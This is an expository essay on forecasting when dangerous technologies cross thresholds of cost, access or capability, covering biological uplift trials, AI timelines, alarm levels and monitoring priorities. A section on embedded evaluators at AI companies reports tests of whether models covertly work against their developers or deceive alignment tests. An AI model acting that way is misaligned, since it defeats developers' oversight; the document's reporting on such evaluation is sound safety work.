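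A tool that removes one obstacle can also help less than that obstacle's failure rate suggests. In the novice trial, more than four fifths of the internet group failed to assemble the DNA. But only about nine people in the group produced the virus, so perfect help with DNA assembly alone could have raised the number who completed all three core tasks only from five to about nine.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which can be used together with the 2018 framework, covers AI tools that design molecules and organisms. Someone still has to test a designed protein in a laboratory to learn whether it works. A designed drug-like molecule has to be possible to make, able to reach its target, and unlikely to affect much else. According to a caption in the 2025 report, the tools also had limited ability to predict how an organism causes disease.

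Design has advanced since then. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to help design complete genomes, and that 16 of the designs became working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not people. The US Congressional Research Service notes that someone still has to make and evaluate an AI-generated design to find out whether it is useful. Tools that take over the making and testing as well would therefore be a sign that the threshold has moved.

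### Does wider access mean more danger?

Ord has argued that ease of use matters because, as biotechnology becomes easier to use, the pool of people who might include someone with "omnicidal tendencies" could grow thousands or millions of times larger. In his book *The Precipice*, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 1 in 30. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar argument about AI in 2026. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his worry that if many malicious but otherwise average people get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

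The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, replies that Ord shows at most that some people want to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad says Ord needs to show that biotechnology will soon enable them to, but raises questions about this instead of giving arguments. He cites an expert on the Soviet weapons programme, who concluded that in 20 years it never produced a biological weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. Ord's main example of a group with the motive is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed people with nerve gas and failed to make an anthrax weapon. Thorstad denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity.

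A commenter on Thorstad's post objects that Ord's estimate runs to 2100, and that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023. Nobody could have empirical evidence of that yet. The objection is fair against the Soviet example, which shows what was hard decades ago. But it leaves Ord's figure of 1 in 30 without much support, because we can't tell how likely something is from the fact that it might become possible.

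If a single person could cause a catastrophe, Ord would clearly be right that the number of people with access matters, as it does in Sotos's model. Thorstad disputes that a single person could, so uplift trials are relevant to their disagreement, but only to a limited extent. Thorstad is arguing about the end of civilization, and an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be a disaster but wouldn't come close to that. Someone could accept his criticism and still think that wider access is dangerous.

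It also matters whether people who want to do harm gain the ability. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism. According to the same article, those who do rarely have the expertise and resources. Suppose that, in a country of 10 million, ten people want to cause an epidemic and one person in 1,000 is able to. If motive and ability are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If a tool raises the share who are able to one in 20, the expected number is 0.5. If skilled people are less likely than others to want to cause an epidemic, the starting figure is below 0.01 and the tool makes a bigger relative difference. But the tool makes almost no difference if the ten would never spend months learning laboratory work, however good their instructions.

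### The same tool against different defences

Defences can put the same tool above the threshold in one place and below it in another. Suppose each person with an infectious disease passes it to 2.5 others on average. An outbreak shrinks if a country prevents more than 60 per cent of those infections, since 1 − 1/2.5 is 0.6. After ten rounds of infection, 100 new cases per round would fall to about 26 in a country that spots the outbreak early and prevents 65 per cent of infections, but rise to nearly 5,800 in one that prevents 40 per cent. An attacker who could make this organism could therefore cause a large epidemic in the second country but not the first, at least until the disease spread across the border faster than the first country could contain it.

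Such large reductions are possible. Thorstad cites an estimate that distancing and similar measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have cut COVID-19 cases 67-fold by the end of February 2020. Proposals collected by the Belfer Center at Harvard include licences for sensitive laboratory equipment and better monitoring of sewage and air to help governments notice outbreaks sooner.

Checks on DNA orders work differently, because an attacker may be able to buy from the least careful supplier. Ord estimated that companies screened about 80 per cent of orders, which gives little protection against someone who knows which suppliers fill the rest. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would make US suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

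These checks also have to change as AI improves. A model can design a sequence that does something dangerous without resembling anything on a government list. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that from 13 October the US standard would require suppliers to look at what a sequence does, but that the government had not issued its promised guidance less than two weeks before that date. In November, Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* listed a Science article on new US rules for ordering synthetic DNA, which had won "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts.

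If AI lets half of all non-experts make influenza, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a median risk estimate of 1.25 per cent a year, up from a baseline of 0.3 per cent. Their estimate falls to 0.4 per cent if AI companies stop users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. These defences would remove about nine tenths of the increase. But the lower estimate also depends on governments requiring the most capable models to be closed. The world doesn't meet that condition, because open-weight models are only months behind.

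The threshold can also move back. If a country stopped monitoring its sewage, it would notice an outbreak later, and an organism it could have contained the year before might cause an epidemic.

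## Forecasting when a threshold will be crossed

Affordability thresholds are the easiest to forecast, because when a technology's price has fallen for years, forecasters can extend the trend. The date of a first working example has no such trend, so forecasting an invention requires a different method and much wider intervals.

### How long a price takes to fall

Prices of improving technologies tend to fall by a similar proportion each year, so it is simpler to work with the logarithm of the price. Let μ be the average yearly fall in the log price, and σ the typical size of a year's random departure from that average. Let a be the log distance still to cover, which is the natural logarithm of today's price divided by the threshold price. If the departures are independent of one another, the time T until the price first reaches the threshold has

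mean(T) = a/μ

variance(T) = aσ²/μ³

The same mathematics describes a particle drifting towards a wall while random knocks push it back and forth. *Capacity Scaling Laws for Boundary-Induced Drift-Diffusion Noise Channels* (2026) applies it to particles drifting towards a receiver, and *Two stochastic versions of the Arps curve decline* (2024) gives the mean and variance for σ = 1.

Suppose a price has to fall tenfold, so that a is about 2.3. If μ is 0.7, the price roughly halves each year. If σ is 0.3, it falls by between 33 and 63 per cent in about two thirds of years. The crossing then takes 3.3 years on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 years. Nine in ten crossings take between 2.2 and 4.7 years, a range that extends further above the average than below it.

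In the drone example, the price of a fleet has to fall a thousandfold before the terrorist group can afford it. With the same noise, the ten-year wait has a standard deviation of only about 1.4 years. The log distance is three times as long, but the uncertainty grows only by the square root of three because years of faster and slower decline partly cancel out. On this model, long forecasts are proportionally more precise than short ones. Forecasters should be suspicious of this result, which holds only if μ is known exactly.

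### What happened to real forecasts

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this kind of forecast on the yearly costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each past year, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and extended it up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

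In theory, the average squared error of such a forecast should grow in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from random departures piling up. The second comes from getting the trend wrong, since a wrong slope adds the same error every year. The two are equal when a forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back. For a forecast of ten years from five yearly changes, the terms are 10 and 20, so two thirds of the squared error comes from the uncertain trend. With 33 yearly changes, the second term drops to 3.

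Farmer and Lafond found that actual forecast errors grew with time much as the theory predicts, but that the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if each year's departure from the trend were independent. A year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another, so fast and slow years cancelled out less.

They also found that fast-improving technologies are noisier. On average, the noise was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, which gives 0.55 for a technology with a μ of 0.7, but individual technologies varied a lot. Hard disks improved at 0.58 a year with noise of 0.32, close to the example above, while DNA sequencing improved at 0.84 with noise of 0.83.

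The table applies their error formula, including the link between one year and the next, to the same tenfold fall. The range runs from the date when the price has a 5 per cent chance of being below the threshold to the date when it has a 95 per cent chance.

| Yearly noise σ | Years of past prices | Range for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 2 to 6 years |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2 to 7 years |
| 0.55 | 20 | 1.5 to 10 years |
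| 0.55 | 5 | 1.4 to 21 years |

The length of the price record hardly affects the early end of the forecast range, but it greatly affects the late end. Five years of very noisy prices can't rule out a trend much slower than the one they show, and a slower trend would delay the crossing by many years. Quite a short record is therefore enough to estimate the earliest plausible date, but judging how long it is safe to wait requires a long one.

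The threshold may be moving too. Farmer and Lafond consider a case where solar panels, whose cost had been falling by about 10 per cent a year, compete with a technology that costs a third as much and isn't getting cheaper on average. The two costs should meet after about 11 years. If the competitor's cost fluctuates more, the expected date stays the same but the range around it widens. Fluctuations in an attacker's budget, or in the number of drones needed to get past a city's defences, would also widen the range.

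I would expect the method to do somewhat worse on a new technology than it did in these tests.

 

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Forecasters can't know in advance which group a new technology will fall into. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there were also signs that progress was slower than predicted. For AI, published rates of progress differ so much that the choice of data series affects a forecast more than the noise within any one series.

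### Forecasts of general AI

Forecasts of general AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, show how much harder it is to predict when something will be invented. The table lists several from 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted in April and May. The forecasting website Metaculus published its figures in a July list of questions. The third set of figures comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by forecasters who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario.

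| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI on sale outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
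| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | The leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to code | Mid-2027 or early 2028, depending on the pace |

Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions. An AI that replaces programmers at one company may be no use to a lawyer. The institute's definition also requires the AI to cost no more than five times as much as human labour, so it combines a performance threshold with an affordability threshold. The first working example could come years before both are met.

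The forecasts also rest on different conditions. The experts' median of 2050 applies only if general AI arrives before 2100, which they think 80 per cent likely, so their overall probability of seeing it by 2050 is about 40 per cent, not 50. *AI 2027* assumes that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, which already looks doubtful because OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September.

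The experts still disagree after allowing for all this. They gave a 25 per cent chance of general AI by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065, again if it comes before 2100. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in forecasts on the panel's earlier questions came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. If 2039 to 2065 is a typical expert's range, a range that also covered the disagreement would be about 1.4 times as wide, or 37 years instead of 26.

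Forecasts have also moved a lot. In 2021 Metaculus forecast that the first truly general AI would arrive in 2049. The forecast moved to 2037 a year later and to 2033 in 2023, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online material for a book that warns against building superhuman AI. The forecast in July 2026 was October 2032, only slightly earlier than in 2023, so if the question has stayed the same, the forecasts have been fairly stable for three years. That stability is mildly reassuring about the method, but it doesn't show that the date is right.

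Experts can underestimate the pace of progress even over a few weeks. The institute asked experts to forecast the longest software task, on METR's measure, that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, but if the length doubled every four months, it would go from about three hours to eight in under six months.

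### Turning an invention into a threshold

Forecasters can estimate when an invention will arrive by extrapolating a measurable quantity that leads up to it. The *AI 2027* forecasters do this with the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers at the leading companies. One of them estimates that the speed-up is twofold today, assumes that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and thinks the automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

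The weak point is the starting value, which a forecaster working from a price series would at least know. The evidence he considers ranges from a METR study with a speed-up of only between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, to an Anthropic staff survey with an average of 4. The wait is 45 months if the starting value is 1.04 and 13 months if it is 4.

He is somewhat reassured that two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of tasks AI can do, gave him nearly the same date. But he supplied the guesses for all three methods, and he and his co-authors acknowledge in the update that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Another co-author cut the model's 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent, partly to allow for whatever the model leaves out. Making such an allowance seems sensible for any forecast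 of this kind.

### Foreseeing an invention without dating it

If Anyone Builds It argues that people can know a technology is coming without knowing when it will arrive. When Szilard warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have predicted that the first one would be ready to test in six years. The New York Times misjudged the timing of flight when it suggested in 1903 that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about two months later.

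These examples were chosen because the inventions came sooner than people expected, so they don't show that inventions usually do. Forecasts can also overestimate progress. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. The argument therefore supports forecasting a wide range of dates rather than an early date.

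A simple model shows how wide the range can be. Suppose the first working example has the same chance of appearing in every year, because nobody can tell how close it is. The standard deviation of the wait then equals its average, whereas in the basic price example it is about a quarter of the average. If the average wait is 20 years, the middle 90 per cent of outcomes run from about 1 year to 60. The invention could appear right away, and if it hasn't appeared after a decade, the average remaining wait is still 20 years.

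Knowing the remaining steps narrows the range. If the invention needs four steps in sequence, each arriving without warning after an average wait of five years, the average is still 20 years but the standard deviation falls to 10. This is one reason to trust a forecast for mirror bacteria, where scientists can name some of the missing parts, a little more than a forecast for something nobody knows how to begin. Knowing the steps still wouldn't help if somebody found a way to skip one.

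### Do trends break?

A single event can also put a technology far ahead of its past trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined 38 trends and found ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress at the previous rate (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). Such events occurred about once per trend every thousand years, but they accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress.

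AI Impacts (2019) found a large, clear jump in about a third of the trends it studied. The true rate is probably lower, because the group was looking for sudden changes and started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, looked at 50 technologies and estimated that about four would show such a jump, and its author thought even that might be too high.

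But a jump worth less than a century of progress can also ruin a forecast. In the tenfold example, three years of unexpected progress would remove nearly the whole wait. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated in 2020) counts another 53 events that were smaller or less clear, but most jumps of only three years would have been too small to be included. Farmer and Lafond's tests are a better guide to the risk for prices, because the actual forecast errors they measured include the effects of any breaks in the trend.

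Some jumps in one measure come from steady progress in another. Until 1919, ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so was roughly four times as fast as the best liner. People could have predicted this jump by following the range of aeroplanes, but not by following crossing times alone. Grace thinks people could have predicted the intercontinental missile in the same way, from the speed of rockets.

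Nuclear weapons show that an invention can bring a jump on one measure and not on another. Over about a thousand years before them, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful for the same weight. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful, so one aircraft could destroy a whole city. Yet Grace reports no clear jump in the amount of explosive power that a given sum could buy.

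After a jump, it may be a mistake to forecast from the old trend. Of 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, 14 had at least one such change at the same time as a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it is right, a forecaster who sees a jump should also consider that progress may be faster afterwards.

### Progress in steps

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (October 2026), M'Hamdi and Jeong found that the best performance of electronic components often improves in short bursts. They used 1.74 million product records from two distributors and looked closely at 29 capabilities, such as memory speed. They defined a substantial advance as an improvement of at least 26 per cent in the leading products from one year with usable data to the next. Of 63 episodes of such progress, 49 lasted a single year. In three-year periods that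 began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the improvement.

Part of that last figure follows from how they chose the periods, since each had to begin with a large gain but didn't have to contain another. They also selected the 29 capabilities by hand, and yearly catalogues can make a gradual change look abrupt. The result differs from the one for costs, where years of fast decline tended to follow each other. Both results could be true, because a manufacturer can release a much better component in one year and then spend several years making it cheaper.

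Steps matter most when the threshold is close. Suppose performance doubles in a single step every four years, and the threshold is 10 per cent above today's level. A forecast based on smooth growth would put the crossing about six or seven months away. But the next step could come at any time in the next four years, and it would take the technology far past the threshold. If the threshold were many steps away, the smooth and stepped forecasts would be much closer.

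More data about the market didn't help to predict the next advance. M'Hamdi and Jeong extended their study to 204 capabilities and gave a forecasting model twenty extra indicators, such as the number of manufacturers and the mix of products. It did worse than a model that used only the history of the best performance. When the larger model put the chance of an advance at 20 to 30 per cent, one followed only about 11 per cent of the time. Prices, sales and buyers' needs might be more useful, but they weren't in the data.

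### A steady index and a sudden score

An example from 2026 is ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. According to its developer, the ARC Prize Foundation, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, has been rising steadily. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts its current growth at 15 points a year, and at that pace it would have risen by only about seven points between March and September.

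A threshold can therefore be crossed suddenly even when average progress is smooth. A score of 50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 would have seemed remote in March, and a model passed it less than six months later. Scores also depend on the software used to run the model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. The 62.7 per cent score is fairer for comparing models, but what a user can do with the model and the best available software matters more for assessing misuse.

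The jump looks less abrupt when a score p is converted to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out the differences near 0 and 100 per cent. On this scale, Opus 5's score was 77 per cent of the way from the March score to Astra's, after about three quarters of the time between the two. A straight line through the March and July scores would have predicted a score of roughly 60 to 68 per cent in early September. Three points are far too few to establish a rule, and nobody could have drawn the line in March, when it would have been most useful, because there was only one score.

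### How wide an interval to use

For a price with a long record and modest noise, a reasonable 90 per cent interval runs from a little over half the expected wait to about twice that wait. If the record is short or the price moves erratically, the late end should be several times the expected wait. If good studies disagree about the rate, the interval should cover all the rates that fit the product and the buyer, not just their average.

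For an invention with no measurable progress, the forecast interval should run from almost immediately to about three times the average wait. That average is a guess, so a careful forecaster would try several values. If experts can name the remaining steps, the interval can be narrower, but it should still allow for someone finding a shortcut.

Forecasting when a performance threshold will be crossed is more like forecasting a price when scores have been rising for some time, are well above zero and measure the ability that matters. It is more like forecasting an invention when scores are still near zero, as AI's were on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026; when one missing part holds everything else back, as with aeroplanes before 1919; or when a single ordinary step would be enough to cross the threshold. As results come in, a forecaster can move from the wide interval used for inventions to the narrower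 one used for prices. This would have been possible for ARC-AGI-3 by July, although by then the 50 per cent threshold was only weeks away.

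## Deciding what to monitor first

Even a careful forecast can be off by years, so people who have to prepare for a dangerous technology also need to watch for signs that it is getting close. The signs they should watch for depend on when the danger begins.

| The danger begins when | What to watch | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| the first working example exists | the technical steps still missing | the few laboratories or companies that could take them |
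| the technology works well enough | how often it succeeds at the harmful task, or a safe substitute | independent tests and incident reports |
| it becomes cheap enough | the lowest price of the required performance | sellers' prices, and free copies |
| enough people can use it | how many people have the skill and the equipment | training courses and equipment sales |

### Where to set the alarm

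The *alarm level* is the value of a tracked measure at which preparation must start if it is to finish before the technology crosses the threshold. If P is the price at which the danger begins, the price falls by a factor of k each year, and preparation takes L years, the alarm level is

A = P·k^L

Suppose a weapon becomes dangerous when its price falls to $10,000, and a defence takes three years to build. If the price halves every year, work on the defence has to start when the weapon costs $80,000. If the price falls fourfold every year, work has to start at $640,000. A government that waited until $80,000 would have only 18 months to build the defence if the price then fell fourfold a year.

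Overestimating how fast prices will fall usually does less harm. If the alarm is set at $640,000 and prices only halve each year, the defence is ready three years early. It therefore makes sense to use the fastest plausible rate. In recent studies of AI, the lowest cost of achieving a fixed result fell 5- to 13-fold a year, which would put the alarm between $1.25 million and about $22 million. In practice, preparation for many AI dangers would have to start as soon as the capability first appeared.

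Slow institutions also raise the alarm level. If the price index comes out once a year and the government takes another year to agree on a response, L is five years instead of three, and the alarm for a price that halves every year rises from $80,000 to $320,000. Random variation in the price also raises the alarm level. With the modest noise in the last section's example (σ = 0.3), a three-year preparation needs an alarm at about $190,000, instead of $80,000, to keep the risk of being late to roughly one in 20.

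The method also works for measures that rise. Suppose the odds of success at a harmful task double every year, and the danger begins at a success rate of 50 per cent. Three years earlier the odds are one to eight, so the alarm should be set at a success rate of about 11 per cent. If the number of people able to use a technology grows tenfold a year, and the danger begins at 10,000 people, the alarm should be set at ten people, the number three years earlier.

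Availability is harder to handle because it can change in a day, when a company publishes a model's weights. It is probably best to start preparing when a closed model reaches the capability, since open-weight models have recently matched closed ones within months.

### Counting the steps to an invention

For an invention, the equivalent of a price is the number of precursors still missing. A *precursor* is a technical step that somebody must achieve before the first working example can exist. Suppose the steps have to happen in order, each takes m years on average, and nobody can tell how close the next one is. If n steps remain, the chance that the invention arrives within the L years that preparation takes is

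1 − e^(−L/m)·[1 + L/m + (L/m)²/2! + … + (L/m)^(n−1)/(n−1)!]

The table uses steps of two years and a preparation of three.

| Steps left | Average time left | Chance that the invention comes too soon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 78% |
| 2 | 4 years | 44% |
| 3 | 6 years | 19% |
| 4 | 8 years | 7% |

If preparation starts with two steps left, the invention would arrive before preparation is finished 44 per cent of the time, even though the average wait is longer than the preparation. Keeping that risk to 10 per cent or less requires starting with four steps left, when the invention is still expected to be eight years away. The risk of starting then doubles to about 14 per cent if monitors learn of each step a year late, or rises to 44 per cent if a shortcut replaces two of the four steps.

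It also matters whether the steps have to be done in order. If different teams could work on all four at the same time, the average wait would be 4.2 years instead of 8, and the chance of being too late would be 36 per cent. Mirror bacteria are probably closer to this case, because one laboratory can work on a mirror ribosome while another works on a mirror genome. Monitors therefore need to know which steps depend on others, as well as how many remain.

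### Seeing inside an AI company

Most of the steps toward a dangerous AI model happen inside the company that trains it, so tests just before release can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that these tests reveal little about a company's own controls, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The companies call these people *embedded evaluators*.

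On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to get this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

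OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They involve four organisations:

| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its own tests missed |
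| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Critics said that this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's staff, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

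Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees that the terms don't meet the pledge. He quotes a condition under which Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, such a dispute could discourage the informal conversations in which evaluators learn what to look for.

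For monitoring, the length of these arrangements may matter as much as the access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Each new training run could produce a danger that earlier ones didn't, so evaluators would have to be present continuously to warn of it. OpenAI says that more such work will follow. Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine is valuable because it lets outsiders know whether a danger went unreported because evaluators found no sign of it or because nobody checked.

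### Ranking three invented technologies

A government with a limited budget has to choose which technologies to watch. A rough estimate of the harm that monitoring one of them would avert is

V = H·c·d·a

In this table, H is the harm if the technology crosses its threshold and nobody has prepared, and c is the chance that it crosses it within ten years. d is the chance that monitors notice in time, and a is the share of the harm that people can still prevent after a warning. All the numbers are invented.

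| Technology | H (deaths) | c | d | a | Expected deaths without monitoring | Deaths averted by monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading organism | 100 million | 1% | 10% | 50% | 1 million | 50,000 |
| AI tool for attacking power grids | 1 million | 60% | 90% | 10% | 600,000 | 54,000 |
| Fleet of attack drones | 200,000 | 50% | 90% | 80% | 100,000 | 72,000 |

Monitoring would avert the most deaths from the drones, which are the smallest of the three dangers, because their price is public and cities have years to respond. It would avert the fewest from the organism, the greatest danger, because monitors would probably miss it. Monitors would almost certainly see the danger from the AI tool coming, but too late to do much about it, so it would be better to strengthen the power grid now.

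Changing a single assumption is often enough to change the ranking:

| Change | New figure for deaths averted | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors in the laboratories raise d for the organism to 40% | 200,000 | Organism |
| Defenders get the AI tool early, which raises its a to 30% | 162,000 | AI tool |
| Cities are slow to install defences, so a for the drones falls to 40% | 36,000 | AI tool |
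| The organism's c is 0.1% | 5,000 | Drones |
| The organism's c is 10% | 500,000 | Organism |

The last two rows are the most troubling, because experts on biological risk disagree by a factor of ten or more. Care with the other columns would not make up for that, so it seems unwise to spend the whole budget on whichever technology ranks first.

Cost helps decide where to start. Suppose a drone price index costs $1 million a year and laboratory inspectors cost $10 million. The index averts 72,000 deaths, and the inspectors avert an extra 150,000. A government with $2 million should start with the index, and one with $11 million should pay for both. The formula leaves out false alarms, which waste money and make people less likely to act on the next alarm.

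### What other methods would miss

*Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005), a US National Research Council report for American defence intelligence, set out an early method for warning about technology. The method rates a technology by its accessibility, maturity and possible consequences. Accessibility is close to the affordability threshold, and maturity reflects progress towards a working example. But the report focused on what adversaries might do, so an analyst who relied on its method could miss an accident in a friendly laboratory.

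*Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) called for continuous forecasting that draws on a wide range of people in many countries. This is a good way to notice developments that one group of specialists would overlook. It is much less useful for tracking a company that keeps its best work secret.

Neither approach makes it easy to choose among hundreds of possible signs. For AI, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) suggest in *Artificial Canaries* that experts name the milestones on the way to some event and draw arrows from each milestone to those that depend on it. Milestones that many others depend on are the "canaries", named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. For example, training methods for many-layered neural networks arguably led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Someone who had watched those methods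 might have anticipated progress in all three.

Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking experts only about what they know. A machine learning researcher may have no special insight into how to reach human-level AI, but can describe the limits of the methods they use every day. The organisers can then turn each limit into a milestone.

A canary gives early warning, but several steps can remain after it, so it may not show how close the event is. The arrival of the last missing part is a much better sign of that but leaves less time to prepare, so a monitoring plan should include both. The experts who map the routes to an invention can all overlook the same one, and their map is of little help once the invention exists and the danger depends on its price.

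Holden Karnofsky's "tripwires" are closer to a decision. In Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a tripwire is a capability that commits a company to particular safeguards, and to delay if the safeguards aren't ready. He wants each tripwire to meet five conditions:

- It has a plausible connection to a threat.
- The safeguards would be hard to put in place.
- Without them the damage could be very large, such as a real chance of more than $100 billion.
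- The description is specific enough to design a test from.
- The capability might arrive fairly soon.

The second condition is needed because people can adopt an easy safeguard right away. The damage also has to be large even after people respond to the threat. AI might be very useful for fraud, but early cases could lead banks to improve detection before the losses became catastrophic. Karnofsky's six candidates include the ability to guide a non-expert through making a weapon of mass destruction and the ability to automate AI research.

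He also proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model passes, no better test is available to show it is safe, so developers should assume it may well have the capability. Cheaper tests are useful as long as a model that fails them would also fail the limit eval.

Someone who used only these tripwires could miss a fall in price. If a model crosses a tripwire at $50,000 a task and the cost later drops to $50, no new tripwire goes off, although many more people can now afford to do harm. The last condition could also exclude an invention that is decades away, even if people would need to start working now to prevent it.

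The most recent of these methods is in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), a World Internet Conference report from a programme led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge. The method sorts situations by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene.

| | Local or reversible consequences | Widespread consequences |
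|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test before deployment and keep the means to intervene |
| Less urgent | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor over the long term and adjust |

This is a sensible way to organise a response to fraud, job losses or failing infrastructure. It works less well for an invention that is far off but would be irreversible. Such an invention is not urgent by the report's definition, so it could end up under long-term monitoring, which is meant for harms that build up gradually, even though it would cause no gradual harm to observe. Testing before deployment can also be too late for a model that is dangerous during training, although the report urges caution in developing superintelligence. The report deliberately sets no numerical thresholds, so two governments could use the same grid and classify the same risk differently.

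### From an alarm to an action

An alarm should trigger a response that people have already agreed on. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose choosing responses by looking at a whole set of technologies, then delaying those that increase a risk and speeding up those that reduce it. They call this *differential technology development*.

Some protective technologies, such as locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, modify the dangerous one. Others protect people from it or replace it. Sandberg's clearest example is encryption. A good enough quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so researchers are developing resistant methods before anyone has such a computer.

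This approach requires somebody to recognise a dangerous technology in advance. Sandberg thinks this is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps or when it spreads slowly. Long before the first atomic bomb, physicists could tell that such a weapon would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. But in the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it for a stealth bomber.

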